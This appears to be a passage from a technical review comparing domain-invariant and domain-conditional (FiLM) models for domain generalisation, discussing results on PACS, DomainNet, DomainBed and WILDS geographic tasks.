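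The assumption that domains are independent random draws is hard to defend in many applications. Hospitals that share data for research may be larger and better equipped than those that later use the model, and researchers chose the four styles in PACS rather than sampling them. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee concerns average performance over new domains, so a model can meet it and still fail badly at an unusual hospital. The guarantee is also specific to a kernel method and doesn't automatically extend to neural networks such as Monteiro's.

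### Hidden groups within each domain

Hospitals may also differ in something that nobody recorded, such as their patients' socioeconomic status. If it affects both the inputs and the labels, it is a hidden confounder. Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, study the case in which it divides people into a few groups. The groups have the same properties everywhere, but their proportions vary between domains. The correct prediction is then a weighted mixture:

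P(Y | x) = Σ P(group k | x) × P(Y | x, group k).

The second factor, the prediction for a known group, is the same in every domain, and only the weights change. Adapting them means multiplying each group's training weight by the group's frequency in the new domain divided by its frequency in training, then rescaling the weights to add up to one.

Suppose two groups are equally common in training. A patch has an 80% chance of coming from group 1, in which case the chance of tumour is 90%, and a 20% chance of coming from group 2, in which case it is 20%. The predicted chance of tumour is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. At a new hospital, group 1 makes up a tenth of patients. The patch's chances of coming from groups 1 and 2 become about 31% and 69%, and the prediction drops to 42%. The more likely diagnosis changes from tumour to healthy, so no fixed function of the patch is correct at both hospitals.

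Prashant and colleagues estimate the groups without observing them:

1. An encoder assigns each input a probability of belonging to each group. It learns to do this by predicting either the source of the input or a proxy, a recorded variable related to the group.
2. A network with a separate output layer, or "expert", for each group learns to predict the label, using those probabilities as weights.
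3. At test time, a method designed for label shift estimates the new group frequencies from unlabelled inputs, and the weights change accordingly.

The third step needs a batch of inputs from the new domain.

The method also assumes that the proxy is independent of the input within each group and takes at least as many values as there are groups. When the source serves as the proxy, there must be at least as many training domains as groups. Every group at the new hospital must occur in the labelled training data. Finally, each group must have some inputs that identify it with probability of at least η, where η is above one half. The error in the estimated group probabilities is at most proportional to (1 − η)/(2η − 1). This ratio is 0.06 for η = 0.95 but 2 for η = 0.6, which is too large to be informative about a probability.

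Prashant and colleagues designed synthetic data from several sources, with three hidden groups that needed very different predictions. On these data, the method reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 46.6% for ERM, 45.9% for DANN and 45.3% for IRM. The invariant methods did poorly even though DANN had the test inputs during training and IRM had the true group labels.

Their tests on US census data gave smaller differences. They trained models to predict income mostly on people from California and tested them mostly on people from Puerto Rico, treating the state or territory as the hidden group. Accuracy was 88.3% for the mixture, 80.5% for ERM and 77.3% for DANN. When the models instead predicted whether someone had moved house in the past year, the three methods scored between 75.0% and 75.8%.

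## What did the direct comparison of FiLM and adversarial training find?

Monteiro and colleagues seem to have made the earliest direct comparison of FiLM conditioning with adversarial training, in a paper from a 2020 workshop on pre-registration in machine learning. Researchers who pre-register an experiment publish their plan before running it, which makes it harder to pick datasets and baselines that favour a method. The conditional model beat ERM by about two percentage points on PACS and almost five on DomainNet, and it beat the adversarial baseline by five points on PACS. However, the same network did equally well without domain labels, so the gain may have little to do with information about the domain.

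### The plan and what changed

Monteiro and colleagues planned to choose from PACS, DomainNet, OfficeHome and VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. They intended to compare their model with two adversarial methods, DANN and G2DM (which has one domain classifier per domain), and two methods for finding invariant predictors, IRM and risk extrapolation. They would choose checkpoints and hyperparameters using only training-domain data. For comparison, they would also include versions chosen using target data.

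In the end, Monteiro and colleagues used PACS and DomainNet. They left out VLCS because it is small, contains only photographs and may overlap with ImageNet. They left out OfficeHome partly because published accuracies seemed to leave little room for improvement. But ERM reached only 65.3% on OfficeHome in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021), though with a smaller network. Monteiro and colleagues also dropped risk extrapolation because its published results were close to IRM's. Their results tables do not include G2DM.

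The most important change was that Monteiro and colleagues used oracle selection for every comparison between methods on PACS and DomainNet, so a network's score is the best accuracy it reached on the unseen domain at any point in training. They did this to make their numbers comparable with published ones. They give scores without the oracle only for the conditional model.

### Distorted digits

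In the pilot, Monteiro and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits with four kinds of distortion and tested them on undistorted digits. The adversarial baseline alternately trained a domain classifier and features that made the classifier uncertain, much like the uniform confusion loss. The self-modulated model shared the conditional model's architecture but learned z without domain labels.

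| Model | Accuracy on training distortions | Accuracy on undistorted digits | Accuracy at identifying the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.97% | 92.51% | – |
| Adversarial | 89.19% | 88.49% | 84.22% |
| Self-modulated | 96.20% | 92.94% | 96.01% |
| Conditional | 96.00% | 93.66% | 99.90% |

The conditional model beats ERM by 1.15 points on undistorted digits, or about 115 of the 10,000 test images. The table has one number per model and no error bars, so it's unclear how much of that lead a second training run would reproduce.

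The adversarial model's deficit is larger, at four points on the unseen domain and almost six on the familiar ones. But its domain classifier still identified the right distortion 84% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The features were therefore far from invariant, so invariance can't explain the low accuracy. The result shows that one adversarial setup worked badly, but it is weak evidence about how well a model with invariant features would have done.

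### PACS

Monteiro and colleagues ran each of the main experiments five times, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. To check whether the conditional model did well only because it is bigger, they also trained two larger ERM models, one with two ResNet-50s side by side and one with the deeper ResNet-101. For comparison, they quote results from *Domain Generalization via Entropy Regularization* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2020), which combines adversarial training with an extra term intended to make the relationship between features and labels the same in every domain.

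The table shows accuracy on each unseen domain with oracle selection. The last column is the average accuracy on new images from the training domains.

| Model | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Mean | Training domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, ResNet-50 | 85.4% | 77.3% | 95.2% | 74.6% | 83.1% | 95.0% |
| ERM, two ResNet-50s | 86.0% | 78.4% | 95.5% | 74.3% | 83.5% | 95.4% |
| ERM, ResNet-101 | 84.8% | 79.5% | 95.1% | 76.7% | 84.0% | 95.0% |
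| Adversarial | 74.7% | 74.6% | 92.7% | 78.7% | 80.2% | 91.9% |
| IRM | 81.7% | 76.5% | 95.1% | 77.8% | 82.8% | 94.4% |
| Conditional | 86.3% | 80.3% | 96.8% | 77.3% | 85.2% | 95.5% |
| Zhao, Gong and colleagues | 87.5% | 79.3% | 98.3% | 76.3% | 85.3% | – |

The conditional model has a higher mean than any of the models Monteiro and colleagues trained for comparison, and is level with the published invariant method. It leads ERM by 2.0 points, but a ResNet-101 without any conditioning closes 0.9 points of that gap. Photos are the only unseen domain where the conditional model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely above those of all three ERM models, and they are also the most familiar domain because of the ImageNet pretraining. There may still be a real difference on the other three domains, where the intervals overlap, but five runs are too few to establish one.

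On sketches, adversarial training had the highest mean in the table, 78.7% compared with 77.3% for the conditional model. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, a possible explanation is that adversarial training discouraged the network from relying on colour and texture, which sketches mostly lack. The adversarial model did much worse elsewhere, falling almost 11 points behind ERM on art paintings.

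Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on the training domains, from 95.0% to 91.9%. IRM reduced it much less, and the conditional model was slightly more accurate than ERM. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that inducing invariance hurts performance in familiar domains and that conditioning avoids this. For a hospital group that wants one model for both its existing sites and a new one, losing three percentage points of accuracy at the existing sites would matter.

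The adversarial and IRM baselines also contain the second network and the FiLM layers, so the five-point gap between the conditional and adversarial models can't be a benefit of FiLM. It comes from training similar networks with different losses. FiLM is also an odd choice for an invariant model, since it gives domain information a second route into the predictor.

### DomainNet

On DomainNet, the conditional model's lead over ERM is larger and more consistent. Monteiro and colleagues quote results from three domain adaptation methods for comparison, but did not train an adversarial or IRM baseline on this dataset. The three methods used a ResNet-101 and had unlabelled images from the target domain during training. The table includes the best of them, the moment-matching method that Peng and colleagues introduced with the dataset.

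| Unseen domain | ERM, ResNet-50 | ERM, ResNet-101 | Conditional | Moment matching with target images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 52.5% | 54.7% | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| Infographics | 19.6% | 21.1% | 23.3% | 26.0% |
| Paintings | 44.1% | 45.5% | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| Quick drawings | 11.7% | 12.7% | 13.3% | 6.3% |
| Photos | 51.9% | 51.6% | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Sketches | 44.4% | 46.8% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
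| Mean | 37.4% | 38.7% | 42.1% | 42.6% |

The conditional model beat the ResNet-101 on all six domains. Their confidence intervals overlap only on quick drawings, where every model was wrong more than 86% of the time.

The other two adaptation methods averaged 38.6% and 38.2%. All three are designed to bring the features of the training and target domains closer together, so they are the closest to an invariant baseline on this dataset. Monteiro and colleagues emphasise that their model performed comparably to methods that used data from the target domain. Much of this result comes from quick drawings, where the adaptation methods scored between 6.3% and 7.6%, worse than plain ERM. Without quick drawings, the conditional model averages 47.9% and moment matching 49.8%. These numbers can't show whether invariance or conditioning works better on DomainNet, because the methods also differ in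 architecture and in who ran the experiments.

The conditional model was also more accurate on the training domains, averaging 66.2% compared with 61.5% for ERM. This 4.7-point gain is almost the same as the 4.8-point gain on unseen domains, so the conditional model seems to classify DomainNet images better in general, with no sign of a special advantage on unseen domains. On PACS, the gain was larger on unseen domains (2.0 points) than on training domains (0.5), but accuracy on the training domains was already 95%, which left less room to improve.

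### Did information about the domain cause the gain?

Monteiro and colleagues tested whether the domain labels helped by setting λ, the weight on the domain-classification loss, to zero. They kept every other hyperparameter the same, so they did not tune the resulting self-modulated model separately. It averaged 85.3% on PACS and 42.0% on DomainNet, compared with 85.2% and 42.1% for the conditional model. The largest difference was on unseen sketches, where the self-modulated model was 1.5 points better, but even there the intervals overlap. The domain labels seemed to help only in the digit pilot, by 0.7 points.

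They considered two explanations. Either z still describes the domain when the network is not explicitly trained to learn it, or domain information does not help and the gain comes from the architecture. To decide between them, they trained linear classifiers to predict the domain and the class from each model's representation of PACS images. The ranges in the table cover the four choices of unseen domain.

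| Representation | Accuracy at predicting the domain | Accuracy at predicting the class |
|---|---|---|
| z of the conditional model | 96–100% | 67–80% |
| z of the self-modulated model | 62–91% | 91–93% |
| Final features of ERM | 90–98% | 94–96% |

The self-modulated model's z contains information about the domain. In all four cases, the linear classifier did better than always guessing the largest of the three training domains, which would be right about 39% to 51% of the time based on the domain sizes in PACS. Monteiro and colleagues take this as support for the explanation that the self-modulated model still conditions on the domain.

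The evidence for that is weak, because a linear classifier can identify the domain even more reliably from ERM's features. Photos and sketches look so different that almost any detailed description of an image will show which it is. The classifier's success also doesn't show that the model uses this information to predict the class. Monteiro and colleagues suggest instead that ERM learns something like domain conditioning by itself. This would explain why it does fairly well on unseen domains, and explicit FiLM layers would then improve on what it already does. Their results are compatible with that explanation, but equally compatible with a network that can recognise the domain without gaining anything from it.

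The PACS results give a reason to favour the architectural explanation. On average, domain labels raised the accuracy of predicting the domain from z from 77% to 98% and lowered the accuracy of predicting the class from 92% to 74%, but accuracy on unseen domains barely changed. If the conditional model did well because z describes the domain, a z that describes it so much better should have improved accuracy on those domains.

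The class column also suggests how the self-modulated model might use z. A linear classifier can predict the class from z with 91% to 93% accuracy, so z is close to a complete classification of the picture. The accuracy is similar, at 90% to 95%, for the scales and offsets that FiLM computes from z. For a picture of a giraffe, the second network may more or less recognise the giraffe, and FiLM may then amplify the matching features in the task network. If so, the modulation would mainly provide a second prediction of the class, and the domain would play a minor part.

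Monteiro and colleagues also made heat maps of the image regions that influence each network, using models trained without sketches. In the conditional model, the domain network responded to the background and other secondary features, while the task network responded mainly to the object. In the self-modulated model, the domain network responded mainly to specific parts of the object, and the task network responded to most of the image. The paper shows only a few pictures, but the pattern fits the idea that z mainly carries class information when there are no domain labels.

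The DomainNet ablation provides very little evidence that domain labels are unnecessary, because λ was already only 0.00003. With five training domains, a domain network that guesses at random has a loss of log 5, or about 1.6, which adds only 0.00005 to the total loss after multiplying by λ. On PACS, λ was 0.05, large enough to change z substantially, so the evidence comes mainly from that dataset, which has four domains and seven classes.

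A more direct test would be to give the trained model the wrong z without changing the model itself, for instance by classifying a cartoon using the z of a photo of the same class, and see whether accuracy falls. Dubey and colleagues ran a similar test with wrong prototypes, but Monteiro and colleagues report none. Monteiro and colleagues also used only images from the training domains for their linear classifiers, so it remains unclear what z contains for a picture in an unfamiliar style, which is the case that matters for domain generalisation.

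Size alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since the larger ERM models still performed worse, particularly on DomainNet. The remaining explanation is how the two networks interact. FiLM lets one network multiply the features of another, which ordinary side-by-side networks can't do before their outputs are combined at the final layer.

### Scales or offsets alone

Monteiro and colleagues also removed parts of the FiLM layers on PACS. Keeping only the scales lowered mean accuracy from 85.2% to 84.3%, and keeping only the offsets lowered it to 84.0%. Both versions still scored higher than ERM with a ResNet-50, which reached 83.1%.

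The full layer was best on art paintings, cartoons and photos. On sketches, using scales alone gave 77.5%, about the same as the full layer's 77.3%. Art paintings are the only domain where the full model's intervals don't overlap with those of either simpler version, so the results modestly support using scales and offsets together. They agree with what Perez and colleagues found for questions about pictures.

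Offsets alone are equivalent to concatenation, so judging by their result, that simpler design might have achieved almost half of FiLM's improvement over ERM on PACS. A ResNet-101 without any conditioning achieved about the same improvement.

### How strong was the adversarial baseline?

The conditional model's five-point lead over adversarial training is impressive only if the adversarial model was good. Several other groups have trained ERM and adversarial models on PACS. Zhao, Gong and colleagues report results for plain adversarial training as well as their full method, and Sicilia and colleagues report results for a version of DANN with an added entropy loss. *Variational Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (2021) and *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) also include results for both ERM and adversarial models, the second paper using DomainBed's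 settings.

| Source | Network | ERM, mean | Adversarial, mean | Adversarial, art | Adversarial, sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monteiro and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 83.1% | 80.2% | 74.7% | 78.7% |
| Zhao, Gong and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 83.9% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 76.5% |
| *Variational Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* | ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 81.0% | 84.3% | 70.8% |
| *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* | ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 83.6% | 86.4% | 73.5% |
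| Sicilia and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 78.7% | 80.8% | 80.2% | 70.0% |

The adversarial model of Monteiro and colleagues has the lowest mean in the table, even though oracle selection gave it an advantage over at least three of the others. Sicilia and colleagues' model scored higher with a much smaller network, using the final checkpoint and no target data. The Monteiro model falls short mainly on art paintings, where the other three ResNet-50 models scored at least 84%.

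However, adversarial training did worse than ERM in three of the five rows. Monteiro and colleagues may have been right about the direction of the effect but exaggerated its size.

One possible cause is too much weight on the adversarial loss. Zhao, Gong and colleagues varied this weight on PACS with AlexNet, an older and smaller network:

| Adversarial weight | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Mean |
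|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 68.4% | 70.1% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 73.6% |
| 0.1 | 68.2% | 70.1% | 90.6% | 64.6% | 73.4% |
| 0.5 | 71.4% | 70.1% | 88.9% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| 1.0 | 64.5% | 64.1% | 83.5% | 66.7% | 69.7% |

Adversarial training scored 1.7 points above ERM with a weight of 0.5 and 3.9 points below it with a weight of 1.0. At the higher weight, it did worse than ERM on art, cartoons and photos but slightly better on sketches. The baseline of Monteiro and colleagues shows the same pattern relative to their ERM model. Changing a single setting can therefore produce a gap of this size, but this doesn't prove that their weight was too high, because the networks and implementations differ.

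Replacing the weak baseline with the adversarial result from Zhao, Gong and colleagues reduces the difference to 0.1 points, with plain adversarial training at 85.1% and the conditional model at 85.2%. The extra terms in Zhao, Gong and colleagues' full method added only 0.2 points, so the published method that Monteiro and colleagues quote performs much like ordinary adversarial training.

The ERM baseline may also be too low. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented ERM was as good as specialised methods across their datasets. Under DomainBed's settings, ERM reached 85.5% without oracle selection, which is higher than the conditional model's 85.2%. Differences in training procedure between research groups thus change accuracy by at least as much as the effect that Monteiro and colleagues measured on PACS.

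### Results without the oracle

The conditional model's mean accuracy on PACS was 81.8% when Monteiro and colleagues chose its checkpoint by loss on the training domains, and 80.9% when they chose it by accuracy. The drop from 85.2% is larger than the model's lead over ERM. ERM would presumably lose accuracy too, but the study has no such numbers for it, so we can't tell from this study whether the conditional model would still be ahead on PACS in real use.

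The DomainNet result is much more robust, because the improvement does not depend on choosing checkpoints with test data. The conditional model scored 41.5% with its checkpoint chosen by loss and 41.3% with it chosen by accuracy, both well above the 38.7% that the ResNet-101 reached with the oracle.

Monteiro and colleagues conclude that domain-invariant and domain-conditional models work "similarly well" on unseen domains. They recommend the conditional approach for practical reasons. It needs no adversarial training, has fewer hyperparameters to tune, and works without domain labels in its self-modulated form. Their claim of similar performance is more cautious than their own tables would suggest, and it is the right reading of the PACS results once a stronger adversarial baseline is included. The DomainNet results don't support a conclusion either way, because they include no comparison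 with an invariant method under the same conditions.

The self-modulated version has the advantage of not needing domain labels, but this also makes it harder to describe as domain-conditional. A hospital could train it on pooled slides without knowing where each came from. The result would be an image classifier with an unusual architecture, and the hospital would have no particular reason to expect z to represent hospitals instead of, say, types of tissue.

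### Later work with a domain-prediction loss

No one appears to have independently replicated the comparison. The closest follow-up is *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, in which Ruth Crasto and Esther Rolf reuse both FiLM and the domain-prediction loss. They derive z from location rather than from the image, and every test domain also appears in training.

Crasto and Rolf repeated the ablation of the domain loss with two location encoders, one trained from scratch and one that builds on pretrained features. The table shows how much the loss changed the FiLM model's result in the worst domain.

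| Task | Encoder trained from scratch | Encoder with pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| Land use, accuracy | +2.4 points | +1.8 points |
| Wealth, correlation | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Species, accuracy | +3.7 points | +5.9 points |
| Flickr photos, accuracy | +0.1 points | −0.1 points |

The domain loss helped in six of eight cases, although one gain was only 0.1 points. The gains on species recognition are several times larger than any in the 2021 ablation. The land-use gains are less certain because they are about the size of the standard errors. A plausible reason for the larger gains is that coordinates don't directly show which biome a place belongs to. Crasto and Rolf clustered the learned location vectors and mapped the clusters, which followed biome borders fairly closely with the domain loss but broke biomes into fragments without it. In PACS, the style is obvious from the image, so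 a domain loss has much less to add.

Even when the domain loss improved FiLM, FiLM did not always outperform ERM. On species recognition with the pretrained encoder, the loss raised FiLM's worst-domain accuracy from 43.9% to 49.8%, still below ERM's 53.1%.

Crasto and Rolf's comparison of FiLM with invariant methods also had mixed results. On land use, FiLM reached about 52% in the worst region with either encoder, compared with 47.6% for ERM, 48.4% for IRM and 49.4% for CORAL. FiLM's standard error was about 2 points, so its lead over CORAL is uncertain. But FiLM lost almost no average accuracy relative to ERM, while IRM and CORAL lost about 2 points. Monteiro and colleagues saw a similar loss from invariance in familiar domains. On wealth prediction, FiLM's worst-domain correlation was 0.52 or 0.57, depending on the encoder, compared with 0.45 for ERM, 0.41 for IRM and 0.39 for CORAL.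 On the Flickr photos, FiLM scored almost 2 points below ERM. Crasto and Rolf did not test DANN.

They also trained FiLM models whose z depended only on the domain label, such as the continent. In the worst domain, these models did better than ERM on land use, at 50.0%, but slightly worse on the other three tasks. So even with the correct domain label at test time, a FiLM layer usually did not improve on ERM. The gains on wealth prediction required the more detailed information in the coordinates, which a model that computes z from the image alone does not have.

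## Do the differences hold on shared benchmarks and real-world data?

On shared image benchmarks, invariant and conditional models usually score within a point or two of each other, and neither reliably beats ERM. The gap is larger when label frequencies differ sharply between domains, or when a model receives extra information such as geographic coordinates. The choice of pretrained network often matters more than either approach.

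### Seven datasets under one protocol

DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's testbed, gives every algorithm the same networks, the same data augmentation and 20 random hyperparameter settings for each test domain. Its seven datasets are PACS, DomainNet, OfficeHome, VLCS, TerraIncognita (animals photographed by wildlife cameras in different places) and two collections of altered handwritten digits, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST. In the first release (July 2020), ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy under training-domain validation, DANN 66.4% and C-DANN 66.1%. On PACS with oracle selection, ERM reached 87.1% and DANN 85.4%.

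The later release, from 2021, has 14 algorithms and required training 58,000 networks. It includes two conditional methods, marginal transfer learning and adaptive risk minimisation (ARM), which are designed to describe a new domain by averaging over a batch of its unlabelled inputs. The table shows results from this release with training-domain validation. It leaves out Rotated MNIST, where all six methods scored about 98%, but the averages include that dataset.

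| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra-Incognita | DomainNet | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 77.5% | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 66.6% |
| DANN | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.6% | 65.9% | 46.7% | 38.3% | 66.1% |
| C-DANN | 51.7% | 77.5% | 82.6% | 65.8% | 45.8% | 38.3% | 65.6% |
| CORAL | 51.5% | 78.8% | 86.2% | 68.7% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 67.5% |
| Marginal transfer | 51.4% | 77.2% | 84.6% | 66.4% | 45.6% | 40.6% | 66.2% |
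| ARM | 56.2% | 77.6% | 85.1% | 64.8% | 45.5% | 35.5% | 66.1% |

Results from the two releases should not be mixed, because ERM's average fell by 0.4 points between them, almost as much as its lead over DANN in either release.

In both releases, DANN scored higher than ERM on VLCS and TerraIncognita, which contain only photographs, and lower on PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, which mix photographs with drawings or paintings. The clearest difference is on DomainNet, where DANN scored 2.8 points lower in the first release and 2.6 lower in the second, with standard errors of 0.2 or less. One plausible reason is that DANN can hide the difference between two collections of photographs while losing little useful information, but to hide the difference between a photograph and a quick drawing, it must discard colour, texture and much else that identifies an object. With only five datasets, though,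 the pattern could be a coincidence.

Marginal transfer learning and DANN have almost the same average score. Marginal transfer learning did better than DANN on PACS and DomainNet and worse on VLCS. It scored slightly below ERM on all seven datasets, so its extra information about the test domain brought no visible benefit.

ARM matches DANN's average only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, it averages 67.8%, compared with 68.5% for DANN and 69.1% for ERM. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Colored MNIST is also the only one of the seven datasets where the domain clearly affects the relationship between image and label. In the others, the domain changes the images but probably carries no information about the correct label. If so, a conditional model has nothing to gain in principle and can be expected at best to roughly tie with ERM. Even on Colored MNIST, ARM's gain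 disappears when the settings are chosen by leave-one-domain-out cross-validation.

ARM did much better in its designers' own test on handwriting from unseen writers, where it led DANN by more than three points. That dataset has hundreds of domains, one for each writer, and other samples of a person's writing can help identify an ambiguous character. DomainBed's datasets have three to six domains, and a model can recognise a cartoon giraffe without seeing other cartoons.

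CORAL has the highest average of all 14 algorithms, so the results are not a general argument against invariance. But its lead over ERM is only 0.9 points, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM for any algorithm. They point out that many of the methods can behave like ERM, because the weight on their extra loss can be set to zero. A score close to ERM's may therefore come from a model with very little invariance.

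### The FiLM result on DomainNet

Neither release of DomainBed includes a FiLM model, but its ERM scores cast doubt on the strongest result for FiLM. On DomainNet, Monteiro and colleagues' conditional model beat their own ERM model by almost five points, but it scored at most 41.5% without the oracle. DomainBed's ERM, also with a ResNet-50 and without the oracle, scored 41.2% in the first release and 40.9% in the second.

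A different training procedure thus gives ERM most of the apparent gain from FiLM. DomainBed crops, flips and recolours the training images and searches over settings such as the learning rate. The FiLM model might also improve by several points with this procedure, which would restore the original gap. Until someone tests this, the DomainNet result supports an advantage for FiLM over one particular ERM baseline, but not over well-tuned ERM.

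### Domains with different label frequencies

In theory, relying on invariant features should cause problems when label frequencies differ between domains. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reprints relevant earlier results from "long-tailed" versions of five DomainBed datasets, in which a few classes supply most of the training images and class frequencies differ between domains. The table shows average accuracy.

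| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra-Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.3% | 97.1% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 58.6% |
| DANN | 77.5% | 96.5% | 79.2% | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| C-DANN | 76.6% | 96.1% | 79.0% | 70.3% | 56.0% |
| Marginal transfer | 76.3% | 96.7% | 79.5% | 75.0% | 58.6% |

On TerraIncognita, DANN is now 6.6 points behind ERM, although it was slightly ahead under the ordinary protocol. Marginal transfer learning is only 0.3 points behind ERM. We would expect this difference if DANN removes information about the animal to hide the location.

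C-DANN should avoid that problem because it matches features within each class. In the worst TerraIncognita domain, it recovers most of the accuracy that DANN loses relative to ERM, scoring 65.9% compared with 61.1% for DANN and 67.4% for ERM. But its average on TerraIncognita is 5 points below ERM's, and on OfficeHome and DomainNet it does about as badly as DANN. Correcting for label frequencies seems harder in practice than in theory, perhaps because rare classes give a domain classifier few examples to learn from.

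Yeom and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain why the damage varies so much. In the bound, the term for a change in a class's frequency is proportional to the model's loss on that class in the training domains. If a model recognises giraffes almost perfectly, it hardly matters whether giraffes make up 5% or 50% of the test images. This fits the results on the long-tailed version of PACS, where ERM is 97.1% accurate and all four methods are within a percentage point of each other.

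That 97.1% also calls for caution, because ERM scores only 85.5% on the ordinary version of PACS. Yeom and colleagues describe a leave-one-domain-out protocol, but a score this high suggests that the test domains also appeared in training. The table probably measures performance under changing label frequencies in familiar domains, and gives only indirect evidence about unseen domains.

Yeom and colleagues' own method, RC-Align, learns invariance without an adversary. One of its losses pulls each image's features towards the average for the same class in other domains. Adding this loss to ERM raised accuracy on the ordinary version of VLCS from 77.5% to 79.6%. The full method also rehearses on held-out training domains and blends training examples. It averaged 73.0% on four ordinary datasets, compared with 68.9% for ERM, 68.7% for DANN and 68.5% for marginal transfer learning. SWAD, which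 averages the weights of an ordinary network at many points in training, reached 72.0% in the same table without matching features. The scores for other methods match published ones, so differences in training procedure may account for part of RC-Align's lead.

### Geographic data from WILDS

The WILDS benchmark is closer to real use than datasets of drawings and cartoons. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* uses two of its satellite-image tasks, FMoW and PovertyMap. In FMoW, the model classifies land use into 62 types, and the domains are continents. In PovertyMap, it predicts a measure of household wealth, and the domains are urban and rural areas. The paper also uses a species recognition task from another benchmark, with 14 biomes as domains.

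All the domains occur in training, but some are rare there. Africa accounts for 2% of FMoW's training images and 12% of its test images. Mountain grassland accounts for 0.3% of the training images for species recognition and 16% of the test images. A good average can hide a failure in one of these domains, so Crasto and Rolf focus on performance in the worst domain.

The table below compares ERM and four methods that use domain labels with three that also use coordinates. GeoCLIP, a pretrained location encoder, turns the coordinates into z. GroupDRO is ERM with more weight on the domains where the loss is highest. D3G gives each domain its own output head and averages the heads' predictions.

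| Method | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst | PovertyMap correlation, worst | Species, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.1% | 47.6% | 0.45 | 53.1% |
| IRM | 64.7% | 48.4% | 0.41 | – |
| CORAL | 65.3% | 49.4% | 0.39 | – |
| GroupDRO | 65.0% | 50.0% | 0.41 | 51.5% |
| D3G, domain labels | 66.9% | 50.4% | 0.37 | 52.3% |
| Concatenation, coordinates | 66.2% | 52.0% | 0.54 | 71.1% |
| FiLM, coordinates | 66.9% | 51.7% | 0.57 | 49.8% |
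| D3G, coordinates | 66.6% | 55.8% | 0.46 | 55.1% |

Every method that uses coordinates beats IRM and CORAL in the worst domain on both satellite tasks. D3G's 55.8% and FiLM's 0.57 were higher than the best results on the public WILDS leaderboards in November 2025, which were 51.8% and 0.53. However, no conditional method is best in every case.

FiLM's failure on species may come partly from the experimental set-up. On FMoW, Crasto and Rolf trained the image network together with the conditioning layer. On the species task they used fixed, precomputed image features, so the network could not learn features suited to FiLM's scaling and shifting. FiLM's worst-domain accuracy on species also depended heavily on the location encoder, ranging from 49.8% to 64.3% across four encoders, while concatenation stayed between 69.0% and 71.8%. On wealth, FiLM's score ranged only from 0.52 to 0.57, and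 it was the best method or tied for best with every encoder.

### Coordinates or conditioning?

The methods with coordinates use information that IRM and CORAL lack, so their lead may come mostly from that information rather than from how the network uses it. Two ablations help to separate these explanations. The first set of columns in the table shows how worst-domain results changed when Crasto and Rolf computed z from coordinates instead of a domain label such as "Africa". The second set shows the effect of adding a loss for predicting the domain from z. Both ablations use the GeoCLIP encoder.

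| Method | Coordinates: FMoW | Coordinates: PovertyMap | Coordinates: species | Domain loss: FMoW | Domain loss: PovertyMap | Domain loss: species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | +1.1 | +0.14 | +21.2 | −0.8 | +0.01 | +0.4 |
| FiLM | +1.7 | +0.14 | −2.3 | +1.8 | 0.00 | +5.9 |
| D3G | +4.1 | 0.00 | +10.2 | +1.8 | +0.01 | +1.5 |

Most of the large gains come from the coordinates. For concatenation on species, the coordinates add 21 points and the domain loss adds less than one. This makes sense because a species may live in one forest but not in another of the same biome, so coordinates carry far more information than the biome's name.

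The domain loss mainly helps FiLM, but doesn't improve its wealth predictions. The best weight for the loss depends on the encoder. With concatenation on the species task, increasing the weight tended to improve encoders trained from scratch but worsened pretrained ones, which at high weights did worse than with no domain loss. Crasto and Rolf suggest that pretrained encoders already have a useful structure. A strong domain loss could presumably disturb it.

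Without coordinates, FiLM has almost no advantage over invariance. When z depended only on the domain label, FiLM scored 50.0% in FMoW's worst region and CORAL 49.4%, a gap much smaller than the standard error of 2 points. FiLM's average accuracy was lower, at 64.5% compared with 65.3%. Monteiro and colleagues argued that conditioning, unlike invariance, preserves accuracy in familiar domains. In this test, FiLM's average accuracy was 2.6 points below ERM's when it had only the label, and only slightly below when it had coordinates. On wealth prediction, label-only FiLM still outperformed CORAL, by 0.43 to 0.39, though ERM did better than both.

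Neither invariant baseline trains against a domain classifier, so these results don't show how well adversarial training would do on WILDS. CORAL outscored DANN on all five photographic and mixed-style datasets in DomainBed's later release, which gives some reason to doubt that DANN would have been a stronger baseline. But both the satellite images and the shift differ from those in the DomainBed datasets. A fair test would also need an invariant model that receives coordinates as an input but whose image features don't reveal the continent.

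The study is even less informative about a domain that is missing from training. A location encoder trained on even a few images from Africa can learn what is special about African land use. For a continent with no training images, the task loss would give the encoder no direct signal about how that continent's coordinates should change the prediction.

### Metadata in medical images

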